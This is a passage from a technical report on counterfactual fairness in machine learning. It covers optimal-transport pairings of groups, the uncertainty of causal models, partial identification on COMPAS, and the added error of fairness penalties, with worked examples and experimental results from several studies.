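De Lara and colleagues pair the members of two groups without using a causal model. They choose the pairs that minimize the total squared distance between partners. This is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort.

Suppose three students in one group scored 20, 24 and 30, and three in the other scored 26, 31 and 35. If they are paired in order of score, the sum of squared differences is 6² + 7² + 5² = 110. If the students with 20 and 24 exchange partners, the sum rises to 11² + 2² + 5² = 150. With one feature, the pairing with the smallest sum always matches people at the same percentile. If the groups differ in size, a person can have several partners with different weights.

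With several features, there is no single ranking to preserve, but the pairing roughly keeps each person's position within the group. De Lara and colleagues applied this pairing to the body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. The female counterpart of a man of 190 cm and 80 kg was 177 cm and 59 kg.

Transport counterparts follow the other group's actual distribution, so none has a grade average of 4.2. They can still be poor matches for unusual people. In the law school data, De Lara and colleagues estimated the pairing from 800 students of each race, and outliers among the black students received implausible partners. Transport also takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 people in each group, the pairing is a table with 100 million entries, and an attribute with six values requires 15 such pairings.

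De Lara and colleagues prove that transport gives the same counterparts as the true causal model under these conditions:

- No feature causes the protected attribute, and no hidden factor influences both.
- A person's features and group determine the background factors exactly.
- The features are continuous and have finite variance.
- The causal map, which takes each person's features to those of the true counterpart, is the gradient of a convex function.

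With one feature, the last condition means the map never reverses the order of two people. With several features, it holds if the causal effect is a constant shift, as in any linear model with additive background factors. It also holds if the effect is a shift combined with the same stretching of every feature.

Their counterexample has two features:

$$
X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = A\,X_1^2 + U_2
$$

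The protected attribute adds the square of the first feature to the second and leaves the first unchanged, so a person in group 0 with features (x₁, x₂) has the counterpart (x₁, x₂ + x₁²). For example, (2, 1) becomes (2, 5). For a smooth map to be a gradient, as transport requires, the rate at which its first output changes with x₂ must equal the rate at which its second output changes with x₁. Here these rates are 0 and 2x₁, so transport must give different counterparts. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, transport must change the first feature for some people, although the attribute does not affect it. A normalizing flow with the correct causal order could represent this example.

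A developer can't test the last condition on data, because it concerns the unknown causal map.

### Several causal models for the same data

Better fitting does not remove this uncertainty. As De Lara and colleagues point out, several causal models can produce exactly the same data and imply different counterparts. In the running example, an alternative to X = U + A is

$$
X = (1-2A)\,U + A
$$

In group 1, the score is now 1 − U instead of 1 + U. The normal distribution is symmetric, so each group's scores have the same distribution as before. If the outcome still equals the score plus noise, no amount of data on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two models. But the predictor X − A, which has no gap under the original model, has an average gap of 1.6 under the alternative.

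For exam scores, one can reject the alternative because it implies that ability lowers scores in group 1. The correct order is often unclear for features such as occupation or neighbourhood.

Hidden common causes are a more realistic concern. One of the two experts in the earlier disagreement attributed half of the one-point difference in scores to background factors. If that expert is right, a person in group 0 with a score of 0.5 has a counterpart at 1.0, not 1.5, and X − A has a gap of 0.5. Regression and transport treat the whole difference between the groups as an effect of the attribute, while the GAN method treats the part that the covariates do not explain as its effect.

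Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) pointed out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* that most of this research assumes no feature causes the protected attribute. But the way people are selected into the data can create a link between the attribute and the background factors. The law school data, for example, cover only admitted students. Admission depends on scores that race has influenced, so background factors can differ by race among admitted students even if they don't among applicants.

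In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) also question the assumption that nothing causes the protected attribute. They note that one can infer the distribution of race from where people live. Their causal model adds a hidden variable that influences both the protected attribute and the outcome.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* offers a way to examine hidden common causes without measuring them. The developer assumes a certain strength of confounding and computes the largest change in counterfactual fairness that it could cause. The paper gives a fast procedure for confounding between two variables and a gradient-based search for confounding among more. Even under strong confounding, counterfactually fair predictors lost less fairness than ordinary ones, whether or not the ordinary ones used the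 protected attribute as an input. So a fair predictor built on an imperfect model can still be an improvement, though the developer cannot determine from data how much confounding to assume.

*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) proposes a method meant to avoid counterparts. One network compresses the features into a representation, and two others predict the outcome from it, one with the protected attribute as an extra input and one without. The networks are trained so that the representation predicts well and the extra input doesn't improve the prediction. In the running example, the raw score already has this property, because the outcome equals the score plus noise and a person's group adds no information once the score is known. The method could therefore return the unconstrained predictor, which has a gap of 1 for everyone.

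### How errors in the counterparts carry over

Zhou and colleagues calculate how much unfairness can remain when the counterparts are slightly wrong. Suppose that each estimated counterpart lies within a distance ε of the true one. Suppose also that the predictor is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features. If the developer averages the predictions for each person and the estimated counterpart, then

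$$
\text{TE} \le L\,\varepsilon
$$

The bound is tight in the running example. Suppose a developer estimates the effect of group membership as 0.8 instead of 1, so ε is 0.2. The unconstrained predictor Ŷ = X has L = 1. A person in group 0 with a score of 0.5 receives (0.5 + 1.3)/2 = 0.9. Her true counterpart has a score of 1.5 and receives (1.5 + 0.7)/2 = 1.1. The remaining gap is 0.2, which equals Lε.

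A similar argument covers a predictor trained with a penalty. Its prediction for the true counterpart differs from its prediction for the estimated one by at most Lε, so

$$
\lvert\text{true gap}\rvert \;\le\; \lvert\text{measured gap}\rvert + L\,\varepsilon
$$

A higher penalty weight can reduce the measured gap, but it does not make the counterparts more accurate. It reduces the second term only if it also makes the predictor less sensitive to its inputs.

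The bound is useful when the causal model is roughly right and its constants are slightly off, but less useful when the model itself is in doubt, because ε is the largest error for any person and nobody can measure it. If the alternative model in the running example is correct, the counterparts are off by 2|U|, which has no upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues also added random noise to the true counterparts in synthetic data. More noise tended to worsen both accuracy and fairness, but fairness more. Such tests need simulated data, in which the researcher knows the true counterparts. For a more realistic test, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model on the law school records, drew students and their counterparts from it, and hid the counterparts from the methods under test. This checks whether a method can recover the generative model's counterparts, but that model may be wrong about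 real students.

On real data, researchers often measure the gap with estimated counterparts. Ma and colleagues do this on an income dataset, using counterparts from their own generator. Training minimised the gaps to counterparts from the same generator, so a small measured gap shows that training worked, but not that the counterparts are accurate.

### Intervals instead of single answers

When the data and the causal graph do not determine a counterfactual quantity, it is still possible to compute the range of values they allow. This is partial identification. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a version for categorical data that does not assume linear equations. It has three steps:

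1. A causal discovery algorithm finds the graphs that are compatible with the data, including graphs with hidden common causes. The researchers then remove those that contradict background knowledge. For example, a current charge can't cause a person's earlier record.
2. Each hidden variable becomes a categorical variable with enough values to reproduce the data and the fairness measure. For four binary observed variables, 17 values can be enough.
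3. The algorithm draws thousands of combinations of equations and hidden-variable distributions that fit the data, computes the fairness measure for each, and reports the range that contains the middle 95%.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. They counted scores above 5 out of 10 as high. The table shows how much the probability of a high score would change if a defendant's protected attribute were different.

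| Change | Defendant's record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other race to African American | Any | 0, from the graph |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Misdemeanour, more than two prior counts | 0.029 to 0.367 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | Felony, more than two prior counts | 0.012 to 0.254 |
| Female to male | Misdemeanour, at most two prior counts | 0.079 to 0.474 |
| Female to male | Felony, at most two prior counts | −0.063 to 0.310 |
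| Female to male | Misdemeanour, more than two prior counts | −0.356 to 0.066 |
| Female to male | Felony, more than two prior counts | −0.408 to −0.020 |

Most of these intervals are wide, and two include zero. For young defendants with at most two prior counts, the sampling did not converge.

The interval for race has zero width because the inferred graph contains no path from race to the score. The effect of race is therefore zero by assumption, not estimated by sampling, and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet African American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this difference (interval 0.235 to 0.277) to hidden common causes of race and the score. They argue that it should still count as unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use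 it against African Americans.

A penalty based on this graph would have no racial gap to reduce. If race affects prior counts, for instance because judges treat the same act more strictly for defendants of one race, part of the 25 points would be an effect of race and the penalty would apply to it. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could give a different graph. They coded race as African American or other, and say that coding it as Hispanic or other would have given entirely different results.

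### Choosing the pairing to suit the predictor

A developer who chooses the counterparts can also pick ones that make an existing predictor look fair. De Lara and colleagues prove that any classifier with demographic parity is counterfactually fair under some pairing of the groups.

In the earlier example, a university admits only the women who faced the fewest barriers. If it admits 30 of 100 applicants of each sex, an auditor could pair the 30 admitted women with the 30 admitted men, and the rejected women with the rejected men. Every applicant then gets the same decision as their counterpart. The pairing also reproduces each group's distribution of features exactly, so checking the distributions would reveal no problem.

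A more extreme case in the running example is the predictor (1 − 2A)(X − A), which equals U in group 0 and −U in group 1. Its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, and it has no gap if the pairing reverses percentiles. But within group 1, it gives the lowest predictions to the people with the highest scores.

De Lara and colleagues conclude that practitioners must be able to justify their pairing unless legal experts have imposed one. They also prove that if a pairing matches the full distributions of the two groups, a predictor with no gap between paired individuals satisfies demographic parity, even if the pairing is causally wrong. A causally wrong pairing can still undermine the protection of individuals.

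### Whether such counterparts exist

All these methods assume that a statement such as "had she been white, she would have scored 40" has a correct answer. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt this for social categories such as race and gender. A counterfactual changes one thing about a person and keeps the rest. If belonging to a race partly consists in how others treat a person, where her family could live and which schools she could attend, then changing her race changes these too, and it is unclear what would remain of her. In the law school model, her residual remains, but that follows from the form of the equation.

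Kusner and colleagues reply that a change of race is shorthand for narrower interventions. This works best when the intervention changes how others perceive a person's race, as in the experiments with names on job applications. It works less well for the law school counterparts, whose scores differ because of everything that race influenced before the examination, and no experiment with names could reproduce those differences.

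The developer could also reply by dropping the causal claim. Transport pairs people who hold similar positions in their groups, and these pairs can be defined without supposing that anyone's race changes. A penalty on the gaps between paired people's predictions then has a clear aim, which is to give similar predictions to people in similar positions. But it no longer aims to give a student the prediction she would have received as a member of another race, so the developer would need a separate argument that people in similar positions deserve similar predictions.

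Kasirzadeh and Smart allow some uses of counterfactuals and propose principles for stating the often implicit assumptions behind them. For a student in the law school data, a developer would have to say whether "had she been white" changes how teachers saw her, which schools she attended or how much wealth her family had. Each choice gives her a different counterpart, so the penalty reduces a different gap.

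## How much error the penalty must add

Even if the counterparts are correct, a fair predictor usually makes larger errors on the observed outcomes than an unconstrained one. Its excess error is its average loss minus that of the best unconstrained predictor. Zhou and colleagues calculated the smallest excess error that a perfectly fair predictor can have. A short extension of their calculation gives the excess error from closing the gap only partway, as a penalty with a finite λ does.

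### The best perfectly fair predictor

Zhou and colleagues assume that the background factors U are independent of the protected attribute A, and that a person's features determine U once A is known. The running example meets both assumptions, since U = X − A.

Under these assumptions, perfect fairness requires the same prediction for everyone with the same U, whatever their group. It does not constrain how predictions for different values of U relate to each other, so one can find the best prediction for each value separately.

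For a given U, write m₀ and m₁ for the average outcomes in group 0 and group 1, and p₀ and p₁ for the groups' shares of the population. Because U is independent of A, these shares are the same at every U. If everyone with this U receives the prediction c, the average squared error consists of the noise in the outcomes, which no predictor can remove, plus

$$
p_0\,(m_0-c)^2+p_1\,(m_1-c)^2
$$

This sum is smallest at c = p₀m₀ + p₁m₁. The best unconstrained predictor, f\*, would predict m₀ for one group and m₁ for the other. The best fair predictor therefore averages the unconstrained predictions for a person and her counterpart, weighted by group shares:

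$$
f_{\text{fair}}(x,a)=P(A=a)\,f^*(x,a)+P(A=a')\,f^*(x',a')
$$

Zhou and colleagues prove the same formula for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, where f\* is a probability. In the running example, the unconstrained predictions are U and U + 1, so the best fair prediction is U + 0.5.

The weights matter when the groups differ in size. If group 1 made up only 10% of the population, the best fair prediction would be U + 0.1. Predictions would rise by 0.1 in the large group and fall by 0.9 in the small one. Equal weights would still give a fair predictor, but its excess error over the whole population would be 0.25 instead of 0.09. *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) studies demographic parity, where the same choice of weights arises. Equal weights move both groups' predictions to a midpoint, and weights inversely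 proportional to group size move the majority's predictions towards the minority's.

### The full price

Substituting the best c into the sum above and averaging over U gives the excess error of the best fair predictor:

$$
\text{excess error}=\operatorname{Var}(A)\cdot\mathbb{E}_U\big[(m_1-m_0)^2\big]
$$

Var(A) equals p₀p₁, which is 0.25 for groups of equal size and smaller otherwise. The difference m₁ − m₀ is the counterfactual gap of the unconstrained predictor. In the running example the gap is 1 for everyone, so perfect fairness adds at least 0.25 to the error. Noise contributes 1 to every predictor's error, so the minimum total rises from 1 to 1.25. A predictor that gave everyone the same value would have an error of at least 2.25. The fair predictor Ŷ = U adds 0.5, twice the minimum, because it predicts group 0's average outcome for everyone with the same U. All these errors are measured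 against the observed outcome, which includes the point that A adds. Measuring them against fair outcomes would give a different comparison.

No perfectly fair predictor can have a lower excess error, however much data the developer collects. This minimum is zero only if people with the same U have the same average outcome in both groups, in which case the unconstrained predictor is already fair.

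Because the formula squares the gaps before averaging them, uneven gaps add more error than even gaps with the same average. If half the population had a gap of 2 and the other half had none, the average gap would still be 1, but the added error would be 0.5. Gaps in opposite directions both add error instead of canceling.

The error that perfect fairness adds also depends on the causal model. Under the alternative model in the previous section, X = (1 − 2A)U + A, a person in group 0 with an unconstrained prediction of U has a counterpart with a prediction of 1 − U. The gap is 1 − 2U, its mean square is 5, and the added error is 1.25. The average of the two predictions is 0.5 for everyone, so the best fair predictor is a constant. Both models fit the data equally well, but perfect fairness removes all of the predictable variation under this model and only a fifth of it under the other.

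For cross-entropy, the price is the conditional mutual information between the protected attribute and the outcome:

$$
\text{excess error}=I(A;Y\mid U)
$$

This quantity measures how much knowing a person's group reduces uncertainty about her outcome when U is already known. Suppose that, at a given U, members of two equally large groups have chances of 0.7 and 0.3 of passing an examination. The fair prediction is 0.5 for both, which adds 0.082 to the expected cross-entropy (using natural logarithms). If the chances were 0.45 and 0.05, the gap would still be 0.4 but the increase would be 0.119, because cross-entropy is more sensitive to differences near 0 and 1. With squared loss, the increase would be 0.04 in both cases.

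### Partial fairness at a finite penalty weight

Zhou and colleagues derive only the error that perfect fairness adds. The solution below for a finite λ is original to this report. It keeps their two assumptions, uses squared error and the squared-gap penalty, and lets the predictor take any form and use A.

For a given U, let f₀ and f₁ be the predictions for the two groups, d = m₁ − m₀ the original gap, and g = f₁ − f₀ the remaining gap. Apart from the noise, training minimises

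$$
p_0\,(m_0-f_0)^2+p_1\,(m_1-f_1)^2+\lambda g^2
$$

First hold g fixed. Raising or lowering both predictions together leaves the gap unchanged, so the best choice makes the average prediction equal to the average outcome:

$$
f_0=m_0+p_1(d-g),\qquad f_1=m_1-p_0(d-g)
$$

With these predictions, the objective becomes

$$
\operatorname{Var}(A)\,(d-g)^2+\lambda g^2
$$

The first term is the excess error. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

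$$
g=d\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(A)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)+\lambda},\qquad
\text{excess error}=\operatorname{Var}(A)\,(d-g)^2
$$

The table applies this to the running example. The last column shows the predictions for a person in group 0 with a score of 0.5 and for her counterpart.

| λ | Remaining gap | Excess error | Share of full price | Two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.5 and 1.5 |
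| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 25% | 0.75 and 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 64% | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| ∞ (limit) | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 1 and 1 |

Halving the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing it completely. The first tenth of the reduction adds only 1% of the total extra error, while the last tenth adds 19%. A developer who can accept a small gap can avoid a good deal of the extra error.

A penalty weight equal to Var(A) always halves the gap. If group 1 made up 10% of the population, Var(A) would be 0.09, and a λ of 0.25 would leave a gap of about 0.26 instead of 0.5. The same λ shrinks the gap more when one group is small.

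If the original gap varies with U, the squared penalty shrinks every gap by the same factor. The absolute penalty instead subtracts the same amount, λ/(2Var(A)), from every gap until that gap reaches zero. In the running example, the absolute penalty closes the gap at λ = 0.5.

Chzhen and Schreuder had already found the same curve for demographic parity. They measure unfairness by the squared distance between each group's distribution of predictions and a common central distribution. Mixing the unconstrained predictor and the best fair one, with weights √α and 1 − √α, reduces this measure to a share α of its original value with the least added error. The mixture adds (1 − √α)² of the error that the best fair predictor adds. When every gap shrinks by the same factor, α equals (g/d)², and the two formulas agree. Halving the squared measure adds about 8.5% of that error, whereas halving the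 gap itself adds 25%, so calling a predictor "half as unfair" is ambiguous without naming the measure.

They also prove that these mixtures form the Pareto frontier, so any predictor that improves on one of them in error or unfairness does worse on the other measure. The average prediction stays the same along the frontier, so if the predictions were salaries, an employer could make them fairer without a larger budget.

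In the table, a very large λ leads to the best fair predictor, U + 0.5. But according to *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025), the prediction loss practically stops mattering as λ grows without limit, so the predictor can learn a constant. At any finite λ, U + 0.5 still has a lower total loss than a constant, because neither has a gap and U + 0.5 has the lower prediction loss. But the prediction loss has so little influence compared with the penalty that a training run with a huge λ may stop before it reaches U + 0.5.

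Errors in the counterparts can change the cost in either direction. When a developer averages predictions using the earlier estimate of 0.8 for the group effect, which leaves a gap of 0.2, the excess error is 0.16, the same as for a penalty with λ = 1 and correct counterparts. An estimate of 1.2 also leaves a gap of 0.2, now in favour of group 0, but the excess error is 0.36. Zhou and colleagues bound the extra cost of such mistakes. If the estimated counterparts lie within ε of the true ones and the unconstrained predictor is L-Lipschitz, the excess error is above the full price by at most

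$$
\operatorname{Var}(A)\big(L^2\varepsilon^2+2L\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_U[\,|m_1-m_0|\,]\big)
$$

Here the bound is 0.11, and the estimate of 1.2 reaches it exactly.

### Restricted predictors and noisy features

These formulas assume a predictor flexible enough to give the best prediction at every U. Reducing the gap usually adds more error if the predictor is restricted. Without access to A, a linear predictor wX + c has a gap of w and an excess error of 1.25(1 − w)², where 1.25 is the variance of the score. Halving the gap then adds 0.3125 to the error and closing it adds 1.25, five times as much as with A, because a smaller w also discards information about U.

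Leaving out the constant term can also increase the error the penalty adds. In the form wX + vA, used earlier to illustrate training, v can lower group 1's predictions, but there is no constant to raise group 0's. Closing the gap with this form leads to Ŷ = U and adds 0.5 to the error, twice the minimum.

In practice, the measured increase in error can also be smaller than the formula suggests. The theorem compares the best possible predictors, but a flexible model trained on few records may learn accidental patterns. A penalty can suppress some of these patterns, which offsets part of the error it adds.

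If the features do not determine U, the added prediction error depends on which variables stay the same in the counterfactual. Suppose the score in the running example also contained an incidental error E with variance 1, so that X = U + A + E. The best unconstrained predictor would be A + (X − A)/2. If the counterpart has the same E, the two scores still differ by exactly one point, so the theorem applies with U + E in place of U, and the added prediction error is again 0.25.

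If the counterfactual redraws E, a person could have a counterpart with any score. Requiring a zero gap for every possible draw would force a constant prediction, which would add 0.75 to the error. Counterfactual fairness requires only equal distributions of predictions, so it permits (X − A)/2 plus a constant. Zhou and colleagues expect a strong statistical link between the features and U to be enough for their method in practice, and they relaxed the assumption in some experiments.

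The formula also depends on U and A being independent. If background factors differ by group, as they may among admitted law students, the shares p₀ and p₁ vary with U. The weights in the derivation then vary too, and p₀p₁ at each U replaces Var(A). At values of U that occur in only one group, closing the gap adds no measured error, because nobody in the data has the counterpart's features.

### Dividing the price among causal paths

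A developer may want to remove some effects of A and keep others, and the law can make the cost of each relevant. US employment law may allow an employer to use a feature that disadvantages a group if the business needs it. Some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a sufficient loss of accuracy as part of such a justification. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, which they cite as context, divide the excess error among three sources of group differences:

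- the direct effect of A
- the indirect effect through mediators
- the spurious effect, which comes from confounders such as age that are associated with A but that A does not influence.

For each set S of these effects, they define a best predictor in which the effects in S are zero. The other effects must remain as large in the predictions as in the outcome, so that the predictor doesn't amplify them. The path-specific excess loss of moving from a set S to a larger set S′ is

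$$
\text{PSEL}(S\to S')=\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat Y^{S'},Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat Y^{S},Y)\big]
$$

If the developer removes the effects one at a time, the losses from the steps add up to the total excess loss. The loss at each step depends on the order, so Plečko and Bareinboim average each effect's loss over all six orders. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors. For each effect, they then divide the average change in the difference between the groups' mean predictions by the average excess loss to get a causal fairness/utility ratio.

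Suppose that, in the running example, being in group 1 also directly added one point to the outcome, so that Y = X + A + noise. The table shows the excess losses for linear predictors with a constant term.

| Order of removal | Loss from removing the direct effect | Loss from removing the indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect first | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Indirect effect first | 0.75 | 1.25 |
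| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Each removal reduces the difference between the groups by one point, so the size of the ratio is 2 for the direct effect and 0.67 for the indirect one. Removing the indirect effect adds more error because a linear predictor can do so only by ignoring the score, which also contains the information about U.

The total of 2 is higher than the error that counterfactual fairness adds in this example, which is 0.25 × 2² = 1. Counterfactual fairness lets the predictor subtract a multiple of A to cancel A's influence on the score. Plečko and Bareinboim do not allow this, because the subtraction would itself be a direct effect. Their requirement is weaker in another respect, because their effects are population averages, in which individual gaps in opposite directions can cancel.

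They trained neural networks with a penalty on the squared difference between each average effect and its target. They chose the penalty's weight, λ, by repeatedly halving an interval of candidate values. If a statistical test on held-out data detected a violation, they tried a larger λ; otherwise, they tried a smaller one. With little held-out data, the test can miss violations, so the chosen λ may be too small.

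One application used 2018 US census data to predict the logarithm of government employees' salaries, with sex as the protected attribute. In a technical report on the same work, Plečko and Bareinboim give the excess loss and the change in the group difference for every step:

| Effect removed | Change in root mean squared error | Change in group difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.20 |
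| Indirect | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.06 to −0.07 |

Removing the direct and indirect effects reduced the difference between men and women, while removing the spurious effect increased it. Removing the direct effect added almost no error, so it had by far the best ratio of reduced difference to added error.

For predictions of reoffending from the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, accuracy was measured by the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Removing the indirect effect, which includes the influence of prior offences, lowered the AUROC by about 0.12 on average and reduced the racial difference by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered the AUROC by 0.06 and reduced the difference by 3 points, so slightly less accuracy was lost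 per point of reduction. The direct effect was negligible.

The ratio is unreliable when the excess loss is close to zero, because a small estimation error can then change its size or even its sign. It is also defined as 0 when the average loss is exactly zero, so an effect that a developer could remove without increasing the loss would receive the same ratio as one whose removal did nothing for the group difference. The two components are more informative than the ratio in such cases.

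Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that there is almost always a trade-off between causal fairness and accuracy. They point out that studies reporting little or no trade-off often use equalised odds, which requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same outcome. A perfect predictor of the observed outcome satisfies equalised odds but violates counterfactual fairness whenever A affects the outcome.

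### Fair regression within strata

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* finds the best fair predictor when features contain useful noise as well as a recoverable trait. In its main example, the trait is a student's ability, and the features include homework marks that also depend on chance events. The paper proves that, under its causal model and with these events redrawn in the counterfactual, counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among people with the same trait value, so predictions must have the same distribution in every group at each level of ability.

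This turns a causal problem into one that optimal transport can solve. The best fair prediction for a student takes three steps:

1. Compute the unconstrained prediction.
2. Find the student's rank by that prediction among members of the same group with the same ability.
3. Take the unconstrained predictions at that rank in every group, and average them using the group shares.

Suppose six students have the same ability. The three in one group have predictions of 50, 60 and 70, and the three in the other have 60, 72 and 84. If the groups are the same size, the fair predictions are 55, 66 and 77 in both groups. A predictor based on ability alone would give all six students 66 and ignore the information in their homework.

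A relaxed version mixes the fair and unconstrained predictions and has the same cost curve as the finite-λ solution.

In practice, few people have exactly the same ability, so the method divides ability into intervals. Wide intervals combine people who differ in ability, while narrow ones contain too few people to estimate the distributions well. With the best number of intervals, the bounds on unfairness and on the added estimation error shrink roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people in the calibration data, so halving them takes about eight times as many people. The paper also proves that no method can estimate the best fair predictor faster in general. The estimation error in Chzhen and Schreuder's linear model falls as 1/n because the model has only a few parameters to estimate.

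The method adjusts an existing predictor without retraining it or using recorded outcomes. It requires each person's group and trait, both for calibration and for new predictions.

A synthetic test shows how much error each requirement adds. The trait raises the feature in one group and lowers it in the other, and the outcome nearly equals the feature. Overall demographic parity can match high values in one group with high values in the other, but counterfactual fairness has to match high values with low ones. Overall parity raised the root mean squared error to 85 times that of the unconstrained predictor, parity within strata to 101 times, and a predictor based on the trait alone to 111 times. These multiples are large because the outcome contains almost no noise. The set-up implies that the three add about 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42 to the squared error.

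The penalty added much less error on the law school data, where the outcome is hard to predict. The following results compare black and white students and take the trait from a causal model like that of Kusner and colleagues. Both columns are scaled so that the unconstrained predictor has a value of 1.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Unfairness within strata |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred trait alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 |
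| Overall demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.088 |
| Parity within strata | 1.054 | 0.009 |

When a neural network inferred the trait instead, enforcing parity within strata raised the error by only 0.2%, but 20% of the unfairness within strata remained, along with 77% of the overall difference between the groups. The smaller increase is therefore weak evidence that fairness required less added error. If the inferred trait contains information about race, the method treats part of the racial difference as a difference in ability and leaves it in the predictions.

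## What experiments have measured

Experiments with counterfactual fairness penalties usually train the same predictor at several values of the penalty weight λ and record how error and unfairness change. In the three studies below that did this, unfairness fell and error rose as λ increased. The increase in error varied a lot, partly because the studies used different models, counterparts and measures of fairness. All three measured error on observed outcomes, which may be biased.

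| Study | Predictor | Weight on fairness | How the study tests fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Lara and colleagues | Linear and logistic regression | λ from 0.0001 to 10 | Real people, paired by optimal transport |
| Di Stefano and colleagues | Boosted trees, logistic regression | λ from 0 to 0.975, as a share of the loss | Demographic parity |
| Ma and colleagues | Neural network | λ from 0 to 1 on real data | Generated counterparts, or true ones in simulations |
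| Zhou and colleagues | Nearest neighbours, small neural networks | No penalty; fair and unconstrained models mixed | True counterparts in simulated data |
| Heilmann and colleagues | Neural network | Equal weight for each axiom | Counterparts from a normalizing flow |
| Dong and Quan | Transformer | λ set from the first batch | Copies with only the protected attribute changed |

### Linear models and paired people

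De Lara and colleagues tested the squared penalty on four datasets:

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Groups | Features | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 35 | 32,724 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | Black, white | 6 | 4,120 |
| Law | First-year average | Black, white | 2 | 13,109 |
| Crimes | Violent crime rate of a community | At least half black, other | 97 | 1,335 |

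The researchers trained a predictor at each of eleven values of λ and repeated the experiment on ten random splits into training and test data. For each person in the test set, they computed the weighted share of counterparts whose predictions were close to the person's own. For the two classification tasks, "close" meant the same predicted class. For the two regression tasks, it meant a difference of at most half the average difference between the outcomes of two random people. A person passed if the share was at least 90%.

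As λ rose, more people passed and the predictions became less accurate. The results varied little between splits. Demographic parity also tended to improve, as it should when a pairing matches the full distributions of the two groups.

The tolerance for regression is loose, at about 0.85 in the running example, where the unconstrained predictor has a gap of 1 for everyone. Raising λ from 0.04 to 0.05 reduces the gap only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the pass rate goes from zero to 100%. The excess error is then 0.007, about 3% of the excess error at perfect fairness, but five-sixths of the original gap remains. A pass rate can therefore make early gains in fairness seem to require even less added error than they do. The average gap would show the change more accurately.

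De Lara and colleagues also compared their penalty with a method by Zafar and colleagues, which aims for the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity exactly. Zafar's method generally lost less accuracy for the same degree of parity, but the penalty did better on counterfactual fairness.

The law school data were an exception, because the demographic parity method behaved much like a perfectly counterfactually fair predictor there. De Lara and colleagues suspect that the two differed little because the model was linear and had so few inputs. The running example supports this. For a linear predictor wX + vA + c, the difference between the groups' average predictions and the counterfactual gap are both w + v. If each person's X differs from their counterpart's by the same amount, a linear predictor that equalises the averages also closes every individual gap. The two criteria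 can differ in a more flexible model, or when the attribute affects people by different amounts.

De Lara and colleagues made separate pairings for the training and test sets, so the pass rate measures whether fairness carries over to new people. Because the same method produced both pairings, the pass rate can't be used to check whether they are right.

### Checking that predictions have not become constant

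A predictor that gives everyone the same value has no gap, so a falling gap could mean that the predictor has stopped distinguishing between people. To check this on the law school data, De Lara and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the outcomes, which gives 0 for a constant predictor. In the running example, this ratio is 0.75 for the unconstrained predictor and 0.67 for the best fair one, so even perfect fairness should preserve most of the variation in the predictions.

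On the law school data, the ratio stayed well above 0 as λ rose, so the penalty had not closed the gaps by making the predictions constant. The ratio has to be read together with the error, because random numbers could have the same spread as good predictions. It also doesn't show whether the ranking of students within a group has changed.

The same experiment tested whether training on transport counterparts also reduces the gap measured with causal counterparts. De Lara and colleagues measured the average squared gap twice, once using transport counterparts and once using counterparts from the linear causal model of the law school data. The two curves were almost identical, as their theorem predicts for a linear model with additive background factors. The result confirms that the procedure works if the linear model is right, which the experiment did not test.

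### Boosted trees and the direct effect

Di Stefano and colleagues penalised only the direct effect of the protected attribute. They tried 40 values of λ on the Adult data and on 71,809 records from a private credit dataset. The protected attribute was sex in the Adult data and whether the customer was over or under 50 in the credit data. For credit they report precision, the share of customers approved by the model who did not default. The last column of the table is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

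| Data and model | Accuracy or precision as λ rises | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted trees | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.10 to 0.06 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.82 to 0.81 | 0.09 to 0.07 |
| Credit, boosted trees | 0.96 to 0.89 | 0.28 to 0.09 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.86 to 0.85 | 0.05 to 0.04 |

Three of the four losses are small. The largest loss came with the largest original difference between groups, roughly as expected if the loss grows with the square of that difference. The figures are rounded to two decimals, which is too coarse to test this properly, since a reported fall from 0.82 to 0.81 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

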